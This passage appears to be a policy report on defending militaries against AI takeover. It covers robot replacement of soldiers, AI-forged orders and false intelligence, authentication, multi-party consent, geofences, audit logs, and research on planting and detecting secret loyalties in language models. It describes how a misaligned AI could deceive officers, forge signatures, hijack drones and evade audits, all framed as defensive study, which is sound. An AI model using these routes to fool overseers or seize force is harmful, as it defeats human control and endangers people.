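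Requiring human approval still gives some protection. An AI in control of fully autonomous drones doesn't have to convince anyone, but if officers must approve each strike, it has to deceive someone each time, and any officer might phone a colleague or recognise the general's address. The experiments with Israeli soldiers and American cadets suggest that many would be cautious. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and an audit might reveal the invented intercepts. A human-judgement rule can therefore force an AI to manipulate officers instead of replacing them, and how much protection this gives depends on how hard they are to deceive.

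### Are limits worth their cost?

The best argument for limits is that a country would still need many people's cooperation to use force. As long as seizing the parliament takes several hundred soldiers, an AI has to keep all of them deceived or willing, and the refusals in Seoul show how much a few soldiers can disrupt such an attempt.

Limits on hardware are also difficult to undo in secret. An AI can copy itself in minutes, but a robot army requires factories, budgets, depots and years of deliveries. If Halvia had a law against robot garrisons, a conspirator would have to repeal it in public or hide several thousand large robots. This advantage disappears if the robots are already in the barracks and only a software setting keeps them dependent on people. A limit therefore protects more if a country adopts it before buying the robots. Campaigners also want rules before autonomous weapons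 become too common to regulate, though for humanitarian reasons.

Treaties could also make these weapons scarcer outside armies. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. An AI with money and a few human helpers could presumably do the same. Bans haven't ended the trade in other weapons and wouldn't end this one, but a ban could keep the most capable autonomous weapons off the open market.

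Opponents of limits argue that rivals won't comply. Russia helped block binding rules in Geneva. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, says American policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. A country that gives up such weapons while its rival keeps them could lose a war, and being conquered would cost it control of its government, as an AI takeover would.

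This objection is serious for a general ban, but less so for a limit aimed at preventing takeover. A country that keeps human soldiers in its capital's garrison protects itself from its own machines, even if its rival cheats. It could still use autonomous drones at the front, since most of them couldn't occupy a capital.

The distinction isn't perfect, because a drone swarm that can't arrest a parliament could still threaten to kill its members. Distance gives some protection, since a drone with a range of fifty kilometres can't reach a capital two hundred kilometres away, but long-range weapons remain a problem.

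Limits on autonomous weapons most clearly weaken defence where people are too slow or can't stay in contact. A ship under attack by dozens of missiles can't wait for an officer to approve each shot, and jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot. The directive and the Coons–Reed bill already allow for the first case by exempting supervised systems that stop sudden or massed attacks by firing at missiles and other objects, not at people. Jamming is harder to accommodate. Many drones in Ukraine let software take over for the last 500 metres, after a pilot has picked the target, but as jamming improves, armies will want the software to take over earlier.

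Limits can also lead to more deaths. A small country that replaces infantry with robots loses fewer of its own people, and if Halvia's government refuses to make that change, it has to explain to families why their children are standing guard where a machine could. Supporters of limits can reply that a garrison in a peaceful capital rarely fights, so keeping it human puts few soldiers in danger. Forbidding robots in a trench on the border would put soldiers at much greater risk of death, for protection against a takeover that might never come.

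## What would protect orders and military decisions from AI manipulation?

Armies can make their officers harder to deceive by securing the channels that carry orders, checking the information that arrives through them, and slowing down irreversible decisions. Some of these defences are decades old, because the designers of nuclear weapons controls worried about forged orders.

### How missile crews check a launch order

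In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, describes the procedure as far as it is public:

1. The president contacts a military command centre, probably the war room at the Pentagon, and chooses a strike plan.
2. The war room asks for a code from a plastic card, the "biscuit", which stays with the president or a military aide. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications, generates these random codes. A match tells the war room that it is dealing with the president.
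3. The war room turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the plan, the launch time, codes that unlock the missiles, and authentication codes.
4. Launch crews receive the message within seconds. They open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its code with the one in the message.
5. If the codes match, the two officers in an underground crew turn their keys at the same moment. On a submarine, four people have to take part.

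Arms Control Wonk (2010), quoting Douglas Waller's book *Big Red*, describes how NSA machines make the sealed cards by stamping the same random letters and numbers on two pieces of plastic. An AI that could imitate the president perfectly would still need the code, and its intelligence would not help it guess a random string.

But the crews never check the president's code themselves. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018), Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a campaigner against nuclear weapons, writes that crews assume an order with matching codes came from the president, although the war room and its backup centres hold all the codes in the message. An intruder who controlled the war room could therefore send an order that crews would accept without the president's involvement. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011),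 Blair also worked out during his service how to launch at least 150 missiles without authorisation.

### Ordinary orders

By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support the president's control of nuclear weapons. These systems serve a rare kind of order that has a fixed format and can come only from the president. In an army at war, many officers send a constant stream of orders by radio, email, chat and telephone, far too many for recipients to open a safe to verify each one.

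A digital signature can automate much of this work. Suppose the Halvian defence minister has a signing device containing a private key, a secret number that never leaves the device. The device computes a short fingerprint of the order's text and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The garrison commander's device has the matching public key, which needn't be secret. It computes the fingerprint again from the text it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If an AI changes "guard the parliament" to "clear the parliament", the fingerprint changes and the test fails. The order also needs a serial number and an expiry time. Otherwise an AI could save a genuine order from a security exercise and send it again a year later.

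Signatures protect only the channels that use them. In *You it's me, standby for deepfaked traffic, over*, a 2023 opinion piece, Robert Dulin argues that mid-level officers, such as battalion commanders, are the most attractive targets because they direct troops but get less protection than generals. An attacker who hacked a commander's personal phone could learn how the commander writes and then text subordinates in the same style. With a stolen radio key and a cloned voice, the attacker could change a unit's instructions about when to open fire. One of Dulin's remedies is to issue challenge-and-reply codes on paper before a deployment, a low-cost version of the sealed card.

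Dulin's attacks are imagined, but someone impersonating Marco Rubio really did contact foreign ministers through an ordinary messaging app. If officials do business that way, an AI doesn't need to forge a signature to deceive them. An army could treat unsigned orders as invalid, but soldiers under fire can't ignore a shouted command just because it's unsigned. Halvia could apply the strict rule only to the few orders that matter most to a takeover, such as moving armed troops into the capital or detaining officials.

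### What the cryptography discoveries mean

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. On 2 December, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*, the NSA said the discoveries affected some systems in current use. The technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and "valid" in CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

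RSA, an older signature scheme, shows why mathematics matters here, though neither company has said that the discoveries affect RSA. The public key contains a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. In simplified form, the signature on a fingerprint *h* is *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The receiver calculates *s*^*e* mod *n*, where *e* is public, and should get *h* back. Anyone who can split *n* into its primes can calculate *d* and sign as the minister without stealing anything, and the commander's device would accept the forgery.

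The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses would let an attacker forge signatures or only read secret messages. Random codes on a sealed card should be safe from both kinds of attack because there is no equation to solve, but the networks that carry launch messages may use vulnerable algorithms.

Post-quantum standards already provide the remedy. These algorithms are designed to withstand quantum computers, which could solve some problems, including factoring, far faster than ordinary machines. The standards use different mathematics, and the two companies report that the weaknesses don't affect them. The algorithms approved for American national security systems include ML-DSA for general signatures, and LMS and XMSS for signing software (Stern, 2026).

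Anthropic caused some confusion about this on 30 November, when it disclosed in a separate set of papers a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. The attack beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM says in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short of breaking the weakest versions. But Anthropic, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), said the results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematical objects on which both standards rely. LMS and XMSS don't use lattices, so a failure of lattices wouldn't let a forger sign new software for radios that rely on either scheme.

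Replacing the older algorithms will take years. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027. The Pentagon's targets are 2030 for high-impact systems and 2031 for the wider force, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*. The NSA calls one danger of the transition "trust now, exploit later", meaning that attackers may one day forge credentials that systems still trust. A radio that accepts either the older or the newer kind of signature is only as safe as the older kind, because a forger will fake that one. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency wants owners of military systems to list everything that depends on digital signatures and plan to replace hardware where necessary.

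### Checking with somebody else

An officer who doubts an order can call back on a second channel. Blair writes, for example, that if a launch order came without an earlier rise in alert, the crews of American missile submarines would surface to confirm it, giving up the concealment that protects them.

The person checking an order has to choose the channel for the check. The Arup employee saw familiar faces on a call, but the fraudsters were running it. In Halvia, an AI that controlled the ministry's telephones could answer the garrison commander in the minister's voice. The commander would need to use a line that bypassed the ministry or send an officer across town to ask.

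Calling back to confirm an order doesn't help when the minister who gave it believes a false report. The army then needs a second source of information that an AI hasn't handled. The American missile warning system compares data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which track missiles in flight. Because the two work on different physical principles, something that fools one is unlikely to fool the other.

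The best-known case of such a cross-check occurred on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered it. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual. RallyPoint adds that the alert had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously quickly.

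Those 30 layers evidently passed along the satellites' mistake. The radar could contradict it, but the Soviet military gave the radar little weight. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalls that the radar operators told him they had registered no missiles, but that they were considered only a support service. He later said he was never sure the alarm was false.

Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve a large barrage worked against an accidental false alarm but might fail against deliberate deception. An AI that knew officers expected hundreds of missiles would show them hundreds. It would have more trouble faking matching data from a separate radar network.

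Other operators have been less independent. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, describes two cases in Coda Story. A faulty computer chip sent American operators several false missile alerts, and twice they began the procedure for a real attack even though they seem to have realised the alert was an error. When Russian command posts received a mistaken preliminary launch command, only one division's post carried out the procedure. The others decided it had to be a mistake because no crisis had preceded it. A second source of information, like the accurate reports in the NATO exercise, is useful only if people are willing to change their minds in response to it.

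### Detecting fakes and marking what is real

Deepfake detectors look for traces that AI leaves in images or sound. When fakes are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine files. If Halvia's ministry receives 10,000 genuine files and ten fakes in a month, the detector will flag about 100 genuine files and nine or ten fakes. More than nine in ten alarms will be false, so the analysts will soon stop taking them seriously.

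The percentages in this example are invented. Makers of detectors publish accuracy figures, but those usually come from tests on known fakes, and detectors tend to do worse on fakes from tools they weren't trained on. The relevant figures would be error rates on an army's own channels, which no army appears to have published.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, expects deception to keep its advantage over detection. In the Coda Story article, he describes fooling a detection system as a "trivial statistical prediction task" compared with recognising that someone has fooled it, and says that attackers can use the defenders' own techniques to improve their fakes. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations, adds that officials who expect fakes may stop trusting accurate data too. An AI could exploit this by persuading a commander that a real warning was a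 deepfake.

*Provenance marks* label what is genuine, which avoids the problem of recognising fakes. A camera or drone signs each picture as it takes it, and later software can record any edits. The mark shows which device took the picture and whether anyone has altered it since. It can't show whether the scene was staged, because a camera pointed at an inflatable tank will still sign the picture. Simple decoys have a long record of success. According to Geist, tests of America's computerised air defences in the 1950s showed that most Soviet bombers would have got through, often thanks to such tricks.

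Neither method does much to protect written reports, which would be the easiest thing for an AI on a military staff to falsify. A signature on a database entry like the one behind the Minab strike could at least show who made the entry and when, so that someone could ask them how they knew.

### Slowing down and arguing

A delay before an irreversible act gives the real minister time to disown a forged order and analysts time to expose a false report. Halvia could require troops to wait twelve hours before obeying an order to enter parliament, and require that the speaker get a copy as soon as the order is issued. Guards already in the building could still fight off an attack immediately.

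The delay before acting on an order or warning has to be longer than the time needed to check whether it is genuine. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and sent a warning of an incoming missile to phones across the state. Knight-Boyle reports that the agency took 38 minutes to correct it by text message, although the military had detected no missile. A president who faced an apparent nuclear attack would have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond, and Blair says that it could be six or less, after a briefing of as little as 30 seconds.

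This pressure comes partly from the weapons. Missiles in silos can't move, so a president who waits may lose them in an attack. Blair would eliminate them and rely on submarines, which can wait months for instructions. The Congressional Research Service reports that others disagree, arguing that a president can always choose to wait and that the option of a prompt launch helps deter an attack. A military that wants time to check for deception needs forces that can survive an attack while it checks.

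If no attack is under way, there is no such deadline. General Robert Kehler, who once commanded America's nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called unexpectedly about using nuclear weapons, he would first ask his own operations centre what was going on.

A commander can also assign someone to argue that a report is false or a plan mistaken, which spares junior officers from looking disloyal when they object. This can become a ritual, though, if everyone knows the dissenter is playing a part. In *The Algorithmic Fog of War*, Rondeaux discusses a short story about a soldier who supervises a convoy's navigation AI. He questions its route, a lieutenant trained to trust the machine overrules him, and the convoy drives into an ambush. Rondeaux concludes that such supervisors need real authority. In Halvia, the dissenter might have the power to hold an order for an hour and to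 see the original intelligence reports. Otherwise, the dissenter would be arguing from summaries written by the AI under suspicion.

Limits on orders drafted by AI would help officials who sign whatever reaches their desks. A model could be allowed to draft an order but not to access the signing key. The minister could be required to write the order's purpose and legal basis personally, and to read the final text on a device that the AI doesn't control. Otherwise, the AI could display one order and obtain a signature on another. A cap on approvals per hour would make it harder to hide a bad order in a batch. American law already has a general rule for nuclear weapons. Under Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, AI must not undermine the authentication of command communications, according to *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

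### Teaching soldiers to ask and refuse

American service members have a legal duty to refuse illegal orders. Kehler's advice for carrying out this duty is to ask for more information about an unexplained nuclear order before considering whether to refuse it. Colonel Kim did much the same in Seoul. An army can practise this by slipping forged, illegal or odd orders into exercises and rewarding the officers who stop to ask about them.

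Training of this kind has to overcome a strong habit of obedience. Blair calls refusal "a weak reed to lean on" for nuclear orders. The war room sends a launch order straight to the crews, so a general who objected at that stage would probably be too late to stop it. Military lawyers have also approved the standard plans in advance, which makes it harder for a crew to call one illegal. The system also allows for refusals. Five crews of two officers share a squadron of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so six of the ten officers could refuse without preventing the launch.

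The designers wanted to be sure that a genuine order would work. An army more worried about being misused could require most of the units involved to agree, but a few traitors or deceived officers could then block a lawful order. An AI might also exploit soldiers' training to refuse illegal orders by convincing them that an order to defend parliament was illegal. It is safer to train soldiers to question orders than to refuse them, because a legitimate commander can usually answer their questions.

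The table matches the measures to the forms of manipulation they mainly stop.

| Measure | What it mainly stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed or coded orders | Forged orders | Stolen keys, broken algorithms, a deceived sender |
| Call-back on a second channel | Forged orders | An AI that controls both channels |
| Independent sources | False information | Sources that share data or software |
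| Provenance marks | Altered or AI-made pictures and recordings | Staged scenes, false written reports |
| Deepfake detection | AI-made pictures and recordings | New kinds of fake, alarms that people ignore |
| Delay | Forgeries and lies that soon come to light | A lie that outlasts the delay |
| Assigned dissenter | False information, a leader's misplaced trust in an AI | A dissenter who sees only the AI's summaries |
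| Training to question and refuse | Plainly unlawful orders, including those of a leader an AI has persuaded | Orders that look lawful |
| Limits on AI-drafted orders | Orders slipped past a busy signer | A signer who trusts the AI's advice |

These measures do little against an AI that openly recruits people. A general who has knowingly joined the AI can sign an order with a genuine key and confirm it by telephone. Requiring a second person to consent to the order would help more.

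### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major, was training to launch nuclear missiles. He was satisfied with the checks on the crews, but his course didn't cover any on the president. When he asked his instructor about this, he was told to put the question in writing. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), Hering reads from his letter, in which he wondered whether he might one day launch because of an "invalid, unlawful order". The air force removed him from the course about six days before graduation and told him that he had no need to know. He appealed but lost his career.

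People usually remember Hering's question as being about a president's sanity, a concern that President Nixon's behaviour at the time made more serious. Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told officers to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from Nixon. But Hering's wording also covers a sane and lawful president who has read false reports. That president's code would match the biscuit, the message would match the sealed cards, and every check would correctly show that the order was genuine. In *Authenticating the Authenticators*, a blog post about the case, Schneier (2011) concludes that any chain of authentication ultimately depends on trust.

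Schlesinger's instruction gave officers someone to call about an order that was authentic but strange. Blair thinks it may have been prudent, but calls it unreliable and a bad precedent, since it let an adviser stand between the military and the elected president. The instruction would also have given an AI another person to manipulate, because an AI that had won over the defence secretary could have used him to delay lawful orders.

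### Speed, shared flaws and obedient troops

Checks take time, and an enemy may exploit the delay. Rondeaux accepts that giving human supervisors more authority slows decisions where speed is an advantage. But delay does much more harm with some orders than with others. Few genuine emergencies, for example, require soldiers to arrest members of parliament within the hour. Halvia could therefore put its slowest checks on the use of force at home and leave its border troops free to react quickly.

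Using AI to check reports and orders saves time, but the checker may share the attacker's flaws. Suppose one model reviews intelligence reports and misses one false report in ten. Adding a second model with the same error rate would reduce this to one in a hundred if the two made unrelated mistakes (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If both were built from the same base model and missed the same reports, the second would add nothing. A defence ministry could measure the overlap by planting false reports and counting how many got past both. But this test catches only unintentional errors, because a misaligned checker could flag every planted report and still pass a different false report that served its purpose. Some of the checks should therefore involve no AI.

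Better authentication could also make troops more willing to obey the wrong person. If President Yoon's orders had arrived with a verified signature, a busy officer might have assumed the system had already checked them and not asked what they were for. Training can teach soldiers that a signature shows only who sent an order, but those who see a hundred valid signatures a day may still stop questioning the orders themselves.

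A usurper who legally runs the defence ministry would also control the office that issues and cancels signing keys. He could cancel the keys of generals who opposed him. Every soldier's device would then reject those generals' orders to return to barracks but accept his orders. Halvia could give the power to cancel keys to a court instead, but an AI would then have a reason to deceive the judges.

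## Which measures guard against both routes, and where do the two defences conflict?

On either route, an AI has to get control of a large armed force before anyone can stop it. Rules that prevent any single person or system from commanding that much force therefore help against both disobedient robots and deceived officers. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists several such rules, including multi-party authorisation, caps on the autonomous force one human can command, geographic locks and automatic records. Forethought was mainly concerned with human commanders and presidents, and some of its ideas are weaker when the machines themselves are the danger.

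### A second person's consent

Armed forces have long applied multi-party authorisation to nuclear weapons. A 2013 US Air Force instruction required units to mark "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people had to be present during any task so that nobody could tamper with a weapon alone. Air Force safety rules require both people to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. Air Force doctrine also describes *permissive action links*, locks that keep a weapon from arming or firing until someone enters an authorised code.

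Forethought would extend the principle to military AI. Orders would pass through several officials in the usual hierarchy or need the approval of several senior ones, perhaps with a judge who could veto the orders. On the replacement route, an AI that had impersonated or locked out one operator would not gain control of that operator's whole fleet. On the manipulation route, the AI would have to deceive a second person, who might know something the first didn't. The rule also helps against open recruitment, because a general who has knowingly joined the AI can't act alone.

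More people don't always make a system safer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, for three reasons. One fault can defeat several safeguards at once (common-mode error), each guard may leave the work to the others (social shirking), and people who feel protected may take more risks (overcompensation). *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three, including common-mode error. Bunn points out in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that these problems are a reason to plan guard forces carefully, but don't show that extra guards would bring no benefit.

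Three problems could arise when two officers must approve a military order. Both officers may read the same false summary, each may assume the other has checked it, and a minister may sign more freely because the officers have to agree afterwards.

### Limits on numbers and places

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets the military buy any number of weapons of an approved type, and a cap on the force under one commander would close that gap. Forethought's standard is that nobody should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that amount may be small. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that 10 per cent of a force could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that plotters win by convincing soldiers that everyone else has already accepted the coup.

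If Halvia divided the four thousand machines in its capital equally among twenty officers, each would command two hundred, or 5 per cent. An AI that stole one officer's credentials would then control only two hundred machines. But if the same AI system ran all twenty units, it would still control all four thousand. To guard against AI takeover, a cap must limit how many machines run on one AI model or take updates from one source, as well as how many one officer commands. A cap also forces an AI that relies on manipulation to deceive more commanders, but this adds little protection if one false report reaches them all.

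A *geographic lock*, or geofence, disables a weapon inside a marked area. Forethought suggests it as one way to make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, and makers of civilian drones have used similar software to keep drones away from airports. A lock around Halvia's capital would block the last step of the replacement route. It would also work if every officer had been fooled, because it is triggered by the weapon's location, regardless of what its commander believes.

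Like a shutdown switch, though, a geographic lock mustn't depend on software that the AI controls, and false navigation signals could make a robot register the wrong location. Halvia would also need a way to lift the lock if a neighbour invaded, and an AI might fake an invasion to get it lifted. Whoever can lift the lock therefore needs the same protections against false information as any other commander. The lock also doesn't restrain human soldiers.

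### Records that outsiders can read

Forethought wants the American government to keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and to treat them as federal records, which agencies must legally preserve. Software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to a congressional committee or to a court like the one that oversees intelligence surveillance. Government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, so the companies can't do this checking themselves.

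Each entry in a log can include a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks its link to the next one and makes the tampering obvious. An AI that controlled the defence ministry's computers might rebuild the whole chain, but it couldn't alter a copy that a court had already received.

A log could expose preparations for the replacement route, such as a change to the list of people the robots obey. An investigator could detect manipulation by comparing what the AI told a minister with the reports it had summarised. Either discovery might come too late. Halvia's robots took the parliament in one night, and a committee that read the logs the next morning could only learn how they did it. Automatic warnings help only if somebody receives them in time and has the power to act.

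The software that reads the logs could also be compromised. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) cites an experiment in which 32 doctored training examples were enough to plant a back door in a classifier, a model that screens another model's text. The post recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in *Conflict of interest* that every institution now positioned to evaluate the leading models for the American government belongs to the executive branch, which might itself want a model that favours it. They propose an independent technical team under Congress. Such a team would also help against an AI, because an AI that had won over the president would still have to deceive auditors who didn't work for the president.

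### Machines that follow the law

A robot or software agent could also refuse an illegal order itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) contrast AI agents that obey the law with "AI henchmen", which break it whenever this serves their user. In one fictional scenario set in 2032, a president facing electoral defeat tells an AI adviser to have a rival killed. Military AI agents hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. The armed forces still have many human officers, but the order doesn't pass through any of them.

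*Law-Following AI* proposes that governments test agents before giving them such jobs and exclude those that aren't reliably law-abiding. Congress could also declare official acts by untested agents void. OpenAI and Anthropic already include rules about obeying the law in the documents that guide their models' training, though it is unclear how well the models comply. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still describe law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable".

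Someone also has to decide which laws count and how a machine should interpret them. One option is for the machine to predict what a court would decide. Davidson told AXRP that it should predict what judges acting in good faith would decide, since otherwise it would join a coup that the judges had joined. He also worries about locking in the wrong answers, because an automated army would have a built-in response to a constitutional crisis whether or not anyone had thought it through. Forethought suggests a narrower minimum, that government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order.

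Law-following robots would protect Halvia well against a president who ordered them to arrest deputies. They would also help against a forged order to do so, since the order would be illegal whoever sent it. They would help less if the AI invented facts that made the arrests look lawful. They may not help at all if the AI in the robots is misaligned, because, as *Law-Following AI* acknowledges, nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably obey any particular set of constraints.

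### Searching for hidden loyalties

Audits try to find a model's hidden aims before deployment. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested them by planting a secret loyalty in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations and at most 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

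The researchers then tried five *black-box* techniques, which probe a model using only its outputs. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served found nothing, even if they knew what triggered its behaviour. When auditors knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 per cent of attempts on one model and less often on the others.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor rated samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they looked. When one in eight conversations was planted, the monitor gave seven the worst rating, and five of those were planted. When one in thirty-two was planted, it gave three the worst rating, and one of those was planted. These numbers are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might hide a loyalty in data that looks innocent.

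Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic and says that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today. The experiment is evidence against this when the loyalty is narrow. Auditors would have more chances to detect a loyalty broad enough to guide a coup, but a more capable model would also be better at concealing it. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, a report on hidden objectives, calls auditing and the other available defences "significantly underdeveloped".

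Auditors checking a model for secret loyalties can list the people it might serve. The May 2026 post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 of the most plausible candidates, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes every well-placed insider at the AI companies. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that testing specific names works better than asking general questions, though testing every name with every possible trigger would be very expensive. Auditors have no such list for a goal that emerged by accident, so loyalty audits protect better against a human plotter than against a misaligned AI.

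An audit could help guard against both routes by keeping a compromised model out of the robots (replacement) and out of the intelligence staff (manipulation). Dillingham and colleagues fear that a secretly loyal model on the intelligence staff would overlook evidence against the person it served. Forethought also recommends recording a fingerprint of each model straight after training and storing it in several places. An army could then check that the model in its robots was the one the auditors had examined.

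### More than one supplier

An army can avoid depending on a single model in case audits miss a hidden aim. Davidson suggests that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. The companies' models could also audit each other. In staff work, two models could summarise the same intelligence separately, and an officer could investigate any disagreements. This would catch a model that distorted the reports, but not a false report that both had received.

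*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that using different companies' models to check each other works better against secret loyalties than against misalignment. Someone who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals' models too, but if alignment is very hard, every company may fail at it. The post also predicts that one company will probably pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable model to check the leader's.

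Governments can also lose this protection by choice. According to Dillingham and colleagues, the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. It later expelled Anthropic for refusing to drop its restrictions, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as safeguards that kept a human in the loop. A government that selects suppliers for their willingness to remove safeguards may end up with several suppliers whose products share the same weakness.

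### Where the two defences conflict

An officer who takes part in a decision can refuse, but an AI can also deceive that officer. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that human oversight of AI targeting often exists on paper while automation bias and institutional incentives undermine it. Removing the officer ends that weakness but also eliminates the possibility of refusal.

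This conflict is less serious when the officer can only block an attack, since even a gullible officer is then one more obstacle. Officers who can start an attack alone are more dangerous, because an AI that deceives one of them gains force it didn't have. Halvia could therefore let many people stop an attack but few start one alone. However, an AI or a foreign enemy could then paralyse the army by persuading some of the people who can stop an attack to block a lawful order.

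Checks that slow down decisions also create pressure to automate them. If two officers need twenty minutes to approve a response and enemy drones arrive in five, the brigade's commander will ask for an exemption or for machines that need no approval. Forethought takes this problem seriously because a democracy also has to survive foreign competition, and it prefers safeguards that leave most military capability intact. Breaking Defense (2026) published a proposal to build human guidance into the software early, so that human choices limit automated ones. A commander might decide the targets, area and hours before a battle and let the drones act quickly within those limits. But the drones might not obey the limits, and the commander might have set them because of a false report.

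Securing orders against forgery can also weaken refusal. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-72 Nuclear Operations* describes procedures meant to ensure that crews respond in time and that an order is "valid and authentic". Human crews might still notice that something was wrong with an authentic order, but a robot built to carry out every correctly signed order would obey whoever held the key. Requiring signatures would keep out a hacker without the key, but it would also make the robots more useful to a usurper who had it.

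Letting robots refuse orders would reduce that danger, but it conflicts with human control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* points out that Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse illegal orders, while governments promise that humans will stay in charge of the weapons. A compromise would let a robot stop and ask for confirmation, but never attack on its own judgement.

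That compromise has its own drawback, because robots that stop whenever the law is unclear would do nothing to resist a takeover. Davidson's plotter needs only 10 per cent of the force precisely because the rest does nothing. An AI whose only power is to shut down another company's robots poses a similar risk, since a misaligned one could disable the units that might have defended the government. Halvia would still need some human troops who could act against the rogue machines without waiting for the law-following ones.

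### A drone brigade with two keys

Suppose Halvia stations six hundred armed drones outside its capital. Both the brigade's commander and an officer on duty at the general staff must consent before the drones can fire.

An AI first tries to hijack the fleet by breaking into the brigade's network. If the two-officer rule is only a setting in the control software, the AI can switch it off or forge both consents. If each drone instead has a separate circuit, like a permissive action link, that won't arm the weapon without codes from devices the two officers carry, the AI gets six hundred drones that can fly but can't fire. It could still crash them into people or buildings. It might also wait until the officers had armed the drones for a genuine mission, so each consent should cover a named area and expire after a short time. The circuit has to enforce both limits without relying on the hijacked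 software.

The AI then leaves the drones alone and forges an intelligence report that foreign saboteurs in stolen uniforms have occupied a barracks near the parliament. The men in the barracks are really the parliament's guards. Both officers find the report convincing and enter their codes. Every lock works as designed, and the drones kill the guards.

Some invented numbers show when the second officer helps. Suppose a report this good fools any one officer 30 per cent of the time, and an officer wrongly blocks a genuine order 5 per cent of the time. The chance of fooling both officers is 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3) if they judge separately, but it stays at 30 per cent if they rely on the same report and react in the same way. The last column assumes that officers wrongly block genuine orders independently of each other.

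| Who must consent | False report succeeds, separate judgements | False report succeeds, identical judgements | Genuine order blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Both of two officers | 9% | 30% | about 10% |
| Any two of three officers | about 22% | 30% | under 1% |

If both officers make the same judgements, the second provides no protection against the false report and doubles the risk of blocking a genuine order. Requiring consent from any two of three officers makes the brigade more dependable in a real emergency but gives up much of the protection against deception.

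Halvia can make the judgements more independent by giving the duty officer a different source of information from the commander's, such as a police patrol that can look at the barracks and report over a line outside the military network. The duty officer should also decide before learning what the commander has chosen, so that neither can leave the checking to the other. These checks might take half an hour, which is acceptable near the parliament but not on the border. There, Halvia could let one officer approve fire against incoming drones.

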